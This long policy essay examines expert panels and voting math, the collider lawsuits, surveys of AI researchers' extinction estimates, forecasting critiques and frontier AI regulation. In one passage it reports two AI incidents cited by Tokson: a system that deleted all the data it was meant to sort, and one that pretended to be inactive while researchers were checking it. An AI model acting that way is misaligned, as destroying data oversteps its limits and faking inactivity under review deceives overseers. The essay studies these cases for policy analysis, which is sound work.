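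He argues that a panel's vote on such questions is, on average, more likely to be right than the agency head's own judgement. He therefore thinks an agency should generally be able to defend a decision in court by pointing to the vote, which he calls "nose counting". He also thinks an agency should have to follow a majority or supermajority of the panel even when it disagrees, unless it can give an "epistemically valid second-order reason" for rejecting the panel's view.

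A first-order reason is about the hazard itself, such as the agency head's belief that a rat study was badly designed. A second-order reason is about the panel, so the agency might show that a manufacturer had paid several members or that all the members had relied on one laboratory. The reason must also bear on whether the panel is likely to be right, so the cost of acting on its finding would not count.

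The rule is demanding. An official who has read the studies carefully and thinks the panel misunderstood them would still have to defer to the panel, because her view is only one more opinion, and usually a less expert one.

### The jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the mathematical case for trusting a majority. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any one voter.

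With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further.

An agency head would have to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than the panel of 11, even though its members are each right only 60% of the time. But the 75% is an average over all the panel's votes, and a narrow vote deserves much less trust than a lopsided one. If she starts with even odds that a chemical is dangerous, each vote for danger multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. After a 6–5 vote for danger, the probability is only 60%, because ten of the votes cancel out. After a 9–2 vote, the odds are 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, and the probability is about 94%.

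Vermeule's rule is therefore much more persuasive for a supermajority than for a bare majority. If an official is as reliable as one panel member and disagrees with a 6–5 majority, she has no statistical reason to defer to it, because counting her own opinion makes the vote 6–6.

### When the vote misleads

The theorem assumes that experts make their mistakes independently, but they often make the same ones because they read the same journals and use the same methods. Suppose that half the time all 11 members follow a single study, which is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. Each member is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only about 68% of the time. Even a huge panel that behaved this way would be right no more than 80% of the time.

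In this example, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a 9–2 vote. Eleven independent experts who are each right 60% of the time almost never all agree, so a unanimous panel has almost certainly followed the study and has only about a 60% chance of being right. A 9–2 split can come only from independent judgement, and the majority is then right about 94% of the time. Real experts may agree because the answer is obvious, but an agency with a unanimous panel should still find out how its members came to agree.

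An official can also choose members for their views. Suppose she fills four of the 11 seats with people who will vote "safe" whatever the evidence, and the other seven are each right 60% of the time. If the chemical is safe, the panel votes "safe" about 98% of the time. If it is dangerous, the panel still votes "safe" about 84% of the time, so that verdict is very weak evidence of safety. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and appointed replacements. Whatever the merits of his choices, a committee's vote is weaker evidence that an official is right when that official has just replaced its members.

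A panel may also have to answer a question that is only partly factual. Two toxicologists can agree that a pesticide will kill one farm worker in 10,000 and still disagree about whether to ban it, because one cares more about cheap food. No study could show which is right, and knowing toxicology doesn't make either of them better at weighing food prices against deaths. In the threshold formula for restricting a technology, experts can vote on p, the probability of danger, but F and M, the harm from a false alarm and from a missed danger, depend partly on what people value.

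The theorem is least useful under deep uncertainty. If a thousand political scientists voted on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and each had a 50% chance of being right, their majority would do no better than a coin flip. For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody can check the experts' past forecasts to see whether they are right 60% of the time or 40%. Related evidence can help, such as how well they have predicted smaller accidents.

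### What the law requires now

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most panels of outsiders that advise federal agencies. These panels can only advise unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. The act requires their membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. An agency may reject a panel's advice for first-order reasons, such as its own reading of the studies, but under *State Farm* it must explain how the evidence led to its choice. Vermeule would require less than this of an agency that follows its panel and more of one that doesn't.

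Some statutes require an agency to explain why it departed from its advisers. Under the Clean Air Act, a committee of seven scientists reviews the national air quality standards, and the EPA must give its reasons if a proposed standard differs in any important respect from the committee's recommendations. In 2006 the EPA kept the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. The D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the agency in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009) because the EPA had not adequately explained how that limit would protect public health. The EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012.

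The EPA did better with ozone. In 2008 it set the limit at 0.075 parts per million, although the committee had unanimously recommended 0.060 to 0.070. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld 0.075 as the limit for protecting health. The judges could not tell whether the committee meant that science showed harm at 0.075 or only that a lower limit would leave a sensible margin of safety, which was a policy judgement for the EPA. A committee that wants its advice to carry weight in court should therefore separate its scientific findings from its policy preferences, as it would also need to do under Vermeule's rule.

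Judges are less tolerant when an agency seems to have rejected expert advice for political reasons. In December 2003, FDA advisers voted 23 to 4 to let pharmacies sell Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The FDA refused the following year, saying it lacked data on girls under 16. In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), a federal judge in New York found that the agency had been influenced by political pressure and had departed from its usual procedures. He ordered it to reconsider. The FDA might have been able to defend a disagreement about the evidence, but it had no good explanation for treating Plan B differently from other drugs.

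Congress can make a panel's advice binding on private companies, but the Constitution limits how independent the panel can be. The Affordable Care Act requires most health insurers to cover, at no charge to patients, any preventive service that a task force of volunteer experts rates highly enough. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 because the health secretary can remove the members at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. If no official could overrule a panel like this, the president would probably have to nominate its members and the Senate confirm them. A court could still enforce Vermeule's rule, because it leaves the final decision with the agency and requires the agency to give a particular kind of reason.

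An agency can also avoid the scientific question by relying on a legal ground, as the EPA did when it repealed the endangerment finding. Vermeule's rule covers only questions of fact, causation and prediction, so it would not apply to such a decision.

### The collider suits

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes subatomic particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine could reach. Before it started, a few critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, asked a group of physicists to review its safety, and they found "no basis for any concerns". Most particle physicists agreed. But many of them hoped to use the machine, so their majority view is a hard test for Vermeule's rule.

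Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the collider. They argued that NEPA required the American agencies that had helped fund it to study its environmental effects first. They also relied on a European statement of the precautionary principle, but Judge Helen Gillmor held that it was not part of American law. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because NEPA covers only "major Federal actions" and the American role in the collider was too small to qualify. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor acknowledged that scientists disagreed about what the collider might do, but she said that NEPA was not meant to bring that debate into federal court, and she did not decide whether the collider was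 safe.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010 for a different reason. In the ruling, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges held that Wagner had no right to sue because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. Even if it were, an order against the American government would not stop CERN, which was not a party to the case. The judges called the fear speculative without discussing any physics. Most judges will probably consider a disaster speculative if few experts believe in it, so the majority view may help keep a case out of court even though nobody has examined how the experts reached it.

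### Examining the experts instead of the physics

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, worked out how a judge could decide such a case if it got past these obstacles. He thought the usual tests for scientific testimony would not help. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a judge may consider whether other scientists have reviewed a theory, whether they generally accept it, and whether it can be tested, but the critics' theory could be confirmed only by destroying the planet.

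Johnson gives general acceptance almost no weight, although it strongly favoured CERN. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and he thinks many experts would fear for their careers if they testified against CERN. The test is also circular, because if physicists had generally accepted the danger, they would have stopped building the collider and nobody would have needed to sue.

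Johnson would instead have the judge investigate how the experts might have gone wrong. He gives four possibilities:

- The scientific theory behind the safety claim may be wrong.
- The scientists may have made mistakes in their data, assumptions or calculations.
- Loyalty to the group or wishful thinking may have misled people who meant well.
- Self-interest or ambition may have influenced them.

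He thinks a judge could order a halt on any of these grounds if the doubts were serious enough. On the first ground, he points out that the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that this one could if space had extra dimensions. Physicists then said that any such black hole would evaporate, until a respected theorist questioned that too. By 2008 they were arguing that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed certain white dwarf stars, which astronomers can still see. This argument relied on eight stars, and for five of them the only source was a single paper from 2007.

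This history is a good reason to distrust claims of complete certainty, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. An argument that someone has questioned may still be right, and a conclusion supported by several arguments can still hold if one of them fails. The history is more worrying if physicists were looking for any argument that would let the project continue, which is why Johnson wants a judge to question them under oath.

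His best evidence about mistakes comes from the safety reviews of an earlier collider on Long Island. Three CERN theorists concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that their calculation showed only that the collider was unlikely to destroy the Earth very early in that period. A second team calculated that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions. They said this left "a comfortable margin of error", but lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 after Kent objected.

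Johnson also borrows an argument from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so the full probability of disaster is

(chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is).

Suppose an expert puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times her estimate. But if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is one in a trillion, the possible flaw adds almost nothing. Johnson cites data on how often scientists make mistakes, including a retraction rate of more than 6.3 per 100,000 papers in a medical database. Such data can help estimate the chance of a flaw, but not the chance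 of disaster if there is one, which nobody knows.

Johnson's evidence about psychology is weaker. CERN depended heavily on the collider, and its physicists formed a close community that tended to dismiss outsiders. These conditions can lead to groupthink, but much the same could be said of many large projects that turned out well. Johnson also emphasizes that a CERN physicist asked a lecture audience to raise their hands if they thought the black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser, but it is hard to learn much from that joke.

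Johnson's method produces the kind of second-order reasons that Vermeule's rule requires. An agency could use it to argue that thousands of physicists who trusted the same few papers should not count as thousands of independent votes. But Vermeule's rule would require evidence, not just a general suspicion, that the physicists' interests or habits had made them unreliable. The agency should also compare their reliability with its own, since agency heads have careers and loyalties that could bias them too.

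An agency can have reason to distrust the experts without knowing what to believe instead. Serious doubts about CERN's safety review might be enough to stop the collider if CERN had the burden of proof, but not if the critics had it, because a flaw in the review is not evidence that black holes would grow. Johnson took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. He thought a disaster was unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a hearing.

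It also matters whether the experts' opinion serves their own interests. Physicists who said the collider was safe were protecting their own work. If most of them had called it dangerous, their stake in it would have made the warning more believable. AI researchers who warn about their own field in surveys seem closer to this second case, although some of them may benefit from making the technology sound powerful.

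### What a majority can settle

Apart from any errors in its physics, the team was wrong to call a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone comfortable. With six billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 1.2 million lives. Physicists can try to estimate the chance, but they have no special authority to say that the rest of the world should be comfortable with it. The team dropped the claim from the revised paper and wrote that it was not attempting to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

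Even complete agreement about the probability of extinction would not have settled whether to run the Long Island machine. Richard Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction in each of ten years. He valued the research at $2.1 billion, the costs at $1.7 billion and extinction at $500 trillion after discounting, which gave a net loss of $100 million. Johnson kept the same probability but raised the value of the research to $3 billion and cut the value of each life from $50,000 to $35,000, which gave a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations, which would reduce the gain to about $950 million. Both men admitted that their figures for the research were arbitrary, and a vote of physicists could not have settled which to use.

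A wide majority of a well-chosen panel can establish that a hazard is credible. This is often what an agency most needs, because it answers the objection that the disaster is imaginary. But the agency must still decide, within any limits Congress has set, how much to give up to avoid the hazard. The doctors in *Reserve Mining*, for example, could not tell the court how to weigh their concern about the fibres against 3,000 jobs.

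## What do AI experts believe, and can their estimates guide policy?

Tokson's argument for regulating frontier AI relies partly on his claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. The newest large survey supports that claim by about one percentage point. When he wrote in September 2024, the claim was true for only one of the four ways researchers had asked the question.

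### The newest surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

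The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% in the survey a year earlier. AI Impacts asked three versions of this question. Across all 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of researchers giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

A majority of 51% is too narrow to rely on. Even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 48% to 54%. They were not a random sample, because nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer. If only 45% of the people invited held this view, but 11.4% of those who held it replied, compared with 9% of the others, the survey would still have shown 51%.

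The researchers answered in December 2024, so the survey doesn't reflect later events. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in these conferences and journals. Some of those people have given their own estimates. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told the non-profit Palisade Research that the chance of extinction was about one in two. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out, and safety staff are overrepresented among them, so the interviews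 show that some insiders are very worried but can't be used to estimate how many.

In another recent survey, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts about the chance of a catastrophe by about 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports an estimate of 21.5% for harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, while NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports 10% for catastrophic harm from AI if nobody introduces more safeguards. Neither figure is a good guide to the risk of extinction, because the experts counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a severe cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone.

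In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a system that can improve itself might become a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. The majority is clearer than in the AI Impacts survey, but the sample is small, and someone who gives a danger a 1% chance can still call it plausible. Nearly half of the same researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

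The Forecasting Research Institute does this more carefully. It runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers. In spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, Bloomberg called the panel the best attempt it knew of and concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

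The panel also considers catastrophes that need not kill anyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. If AI does progress that fast, people will be able to check in 2040 whether the experts were too pessimistic, which they could not do with an estimate of extinction.

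### The survey behind the majority claim

The majority Tokson reports almost certainly comes from the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. The results appeared in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), eight months before his article. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version in October 2025.

Nearly all respondents answered a general question in which they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person then got one of three questions about extinction.

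| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances wipe out humanity or disempower it as severely and permanently | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same harm, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same harm from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

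So there was a majority only when the question mentioned a loss of control. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, which also describes the question with the 100-year limit, puts the highest share at 51.4%, or about 340 of the 661 people. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, there would have been no majority. Combining the answers to all three extinction questions gives about 47%.

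The wording that produced the majority also makes it harder to interpret. Extinction through a loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the gap, but mentioning a loss of control probably also made the danger easier to imagine.

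Grace and colleagues write in one place that these researchers gave a "greater than 10%" chance, and in another that they gave "at least" 10%. The difference matters because many people choose 10%, a round number. "At least" must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, and it was not.

A different cut-off would have changed the headline. On the general question, 58% of experts gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad result, so a majority took the danger seriously on that measure. But 68% thought good results were more likely than bad ones. When the 2024 survey asked researchers what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Many researchers who see a serious risk therefore don't want AI development to slow down.

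Critics have criticized the survey over who took part and who funded it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention complaints that people who chose to reply may differ from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying participants and saying little about the subject in the invitation. They also looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. Grace and colleagues disclose funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

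Only 10.3% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This is fairly good evidence against the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but it also means that about nine in ten respondents estimated the chance of extinction without having thought extensively about the subject. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, but that may be because worried people spend more time thinking about it.

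The answers to another question show how unstable such estimates can be. Researchers answered one of two logically equivalent versions. Some gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave the probability that machines would do so by certain years, which implied a wait of 34 years.

Other groups of experts have also given different answers. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, according to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more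 about misinformation. But a policymaker who reads only one of these surveys could easily misjudge what the field thinks.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters.

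These figures look lower than those from the AI Impacts surveys partly because the event was narrower. It had to happen by 2100, and a permanent loss of human power didn't count. The AI experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid people for persuading others. If the two groups had disagreed only because they knew different facts, months of argument should have brought them closer together. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to much broader differences in worldview.

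The tournament's organizers also asked members of the public. College graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were far lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events with the odds of each. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar might affect AI researchers, though probably less, since they are used to working with numbers.

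### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, recently called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use such estimates, because nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

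Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does when it uses other drivers' accidents to set a premium. People have tried this for AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that no event is exactly like an earlier one, so similarity is a matter of degree.

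A forecaster can also work from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to calculate how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but they can't determine from this whether people could control the system.

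Without comparable events or a theory, a forecaster can offer only her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the tournament participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might come up with, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

### Could a track record help?

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain her methods if she has usually been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't justify trusting forecasts of extinction, because it hardly shows whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

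They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing this in their scores under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between her probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

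These numbers are so large because F and G disagree only about events with a true probability below 1%. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the example assumes, that is one event in a hundred, and even then the disagreement is small. Averaged over all events, F's advantage comes to about 0.000025 points per forecast under the logarithmic rule and 0.00000033 under the Brier score. Luck typically moves the score on a single event by about 0.3. Averaging over N forecasts divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so the number needed to shrink it to the size of F's advantage is

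(0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 140 million

under the logarithmic rule, and

(0.3 / 0.00000033)² ≈ 800 billion

under the Brier score.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that F and G forecast different events, which makes the task much harder because luck then affects their scores independently. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. A more direct test, which needs far fewer forecasts, is to look only at events to which G gave exactly 1%. If none of 300 such events happens, and the events are independent, G's 1% was probably too high, just as 300 trials without a disaster suggest that a product's risk is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such errors "simply empirically undetectable".

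Their other objection to track records is better. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her, because elections have little to do with aliens. Likewise, a forecaster could prove she is good at judging the small chances of coups and earthquakes without showing that she knows anything about extinction from AI.

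Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may raise the estimates further. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% about a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a range in mind should report its higher end.

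This last point doesn't show a bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, which is also the right figure for an agency calculating an expected loss. The points about who becomes an AI researcher or forecaster are more plausible, although nobody has measured the size of these effects. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers.

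### Splitting the risk into steps

Tokson replies that human extinction from AI is less unprecedented than it looks, because each of the three steps it would require has precedents. Researchers would have to build AI with greater general abilities than people, the AI would have to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and it would have to drive humanity extinct. Someone could estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three.

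For the first step, he points to chess, Go and the many standardized tests on which AI already beats the average person. For the second, he describes a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all instead, and another that pretended to be inactive while researchers were checking it. Companies and employees also often fail the people they are supposed to serve. For the third, he points out that other species have been dying out 100 to 1,000 times faster since humans came to dominate the planet.

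These precedents make each step easier to take seriously, but they don't establish its probability. A list of AI systems that misbehaved doesn't show how many behaved well, or whether a far more capable system would be easier or harder to control. The extinction rate shows that humans are dangerous to other species, but not what share of species they have wiped out. So the lack of comparable events is a problem for estimating each step, as it was for the whole estimate.

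Multiplying the steps can make the uncertainty much worse. Suppose the precedents show only that each probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The chance of extinction is then between

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

and

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or between 0.1% and about 73%. An agency that should act if the chance is above 1% still wouldn't know what to do. If it could narrow each step to between 0.3 and 0.7, the result would be between 2.7% and about 34%, and it should act. But even the lower limit of 0.1 is an assumption. If each step could be as unlikely as 0.01, the chance of extinction could be one in a million.

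The result also depends on how many steps the analyst lists. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance gets 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six. She can avoid this by estimating each step's probability as if the earlier steps had already occurred, which may make later steps much more likely, but people find that hard to do. She could also miss other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to make a deadly virus, which would make her answer too low.

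Tokson's method is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk. If a safety rule halves the chance that a very capable AI pursues harmful goals, and doesn't change the probabilities of the other steps, it halves the chance of extinction by this route, whether that chance was 0.1% or 73%. An agency could gather evidence about how such a rule affects existing systems, but it would still have to judge whether the rule would work on more capable ones.

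### A forecaster's defence

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has also answered Narayanan and Kapoor. He has a professional interest in the matter, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, but in vague words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it is fair to ask how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

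To show that numbers are clearer than words, he imagines an optimist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. The optimist thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Her estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her stated figure. The inconsistency helps his case, in a way, because nobody could have noticed it if she had called the risk "negligible" and then "worrying".

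He also values forecasts for showing how opinion changes. In December 2021 Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on February 11, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. The example is impressive, but he chose it knowing how it had turned out. The forecasters could also watch Russian troops gathering at the border, and the outcome was soon known.

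The two sides agree more than their articles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because people can check them. The Metaculus employee thinks the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. An agency could therefore ask forecasters to predict those earlier events and track their accuracy, without asking them to estimate the chance of extinction.

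### How much accuracy does an agency need?

An agency may not need to know whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. The earlier break-even calculation valued extinction at $600 trillion, so a $10 billion rule had to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 60,000. A long halt to frontier development might cost $10 trillion, in which case it would have to lower that chance by 1 in 60.

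| Estimate of extinction risk | Share of the risk a $10 billion rule must remove | Share a $10 trillion measure must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 1 in 1,800 | More than half |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 230 | Impossible |
| 1 in a million | Impossible | Impossible |

The dispute between AI experts and superforecasters hardly matters for the cheap rule, because a rule that does any real good should remove more than 1 part in 230 of the risk. Whether a majority of researchers say 10% matters even less. But the choice of estimate can determine whether the expensive measure is justified, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these estimates is reliable enough for that. They would probably also object to using the estimates to support the cheap rule, since they think even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates.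 But to reject the cheap rule on that ground, an official would need some reason to think the true chance is closer to one in a million.

She would also have to know whether the rule works, which she can't learn from a survey that covers only the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. It could also ask what would happen under a particular law, preferably focusing on outcomes people could check within a few years, such as the number of serious accidents.

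## Is doing nothing a defensible default for frontier AI?

Developers in the United States don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model, so development continues while forecasters argue about the risk of extinction. It is subject to a few new reporting laws and to older laws on matters such as fraud and product safety. Hardly anyone defends doing nothing at all, but people disagree about whether uncertainty is a good reason to keep this default until there is better evidence.

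### The case for restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the legitimacy of government. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". An official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and she can't do that if the forecaster had no method. They think the explanation matters most when a policy imposes a large burden that falls unevenly. For example, if a government stopped developers from publishing models that anyone can download and modify, the people and companies that rely on such models would give up something valuable to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

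They conclude that people who want restrictions must provide the evidence for them. If someone argued for a restriction using low forecasts of extinction, they would want to check whether those forecasts were too low.

Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing law. He is right if one reasonable objector is enough to defeat a rule. Four of the nine judges in the lead case voted against the EPA, though later research showed that lead harms children at much lower levels than the agency had feared. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a forecast needs less justification when the policy is less drastic, such as preparing for economic disruption. This suggests a more moderate principle, that a rule needs a stronger case the more it takes away. An official could follow both this principle and Judge Wright's view that a graver harm justifies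 action at a lower probability.

Even the moderate principle protects people only from the government. A developer that releases a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they may reasonably reject the developer's belief that the model is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that state coercion needs a special justification. That is a good reason to choose the least restrictive rule that works, but a weak reason to leave people exposed to a serious danger.

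They oppose restricting AI development, but they don't want governments to do nothing either. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. A commenter on their essay asked whether such policies should also do good on balance if the risk is high. Adding that condition is sensible, because a measure worth having for other reasons may still be useless against a catastrophe.

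In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bronwyn Howell (2024) objects to regulators' use of risk management, which assumes that people know the possible outcomes. That assumption was reasonable for older software, which engineers designed to be precise. But nobody fully understands generative models, whose results vary endlessly, or the societies in which people use them. Howell concludes that rules built on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses, along with compensation and insurance for harms.

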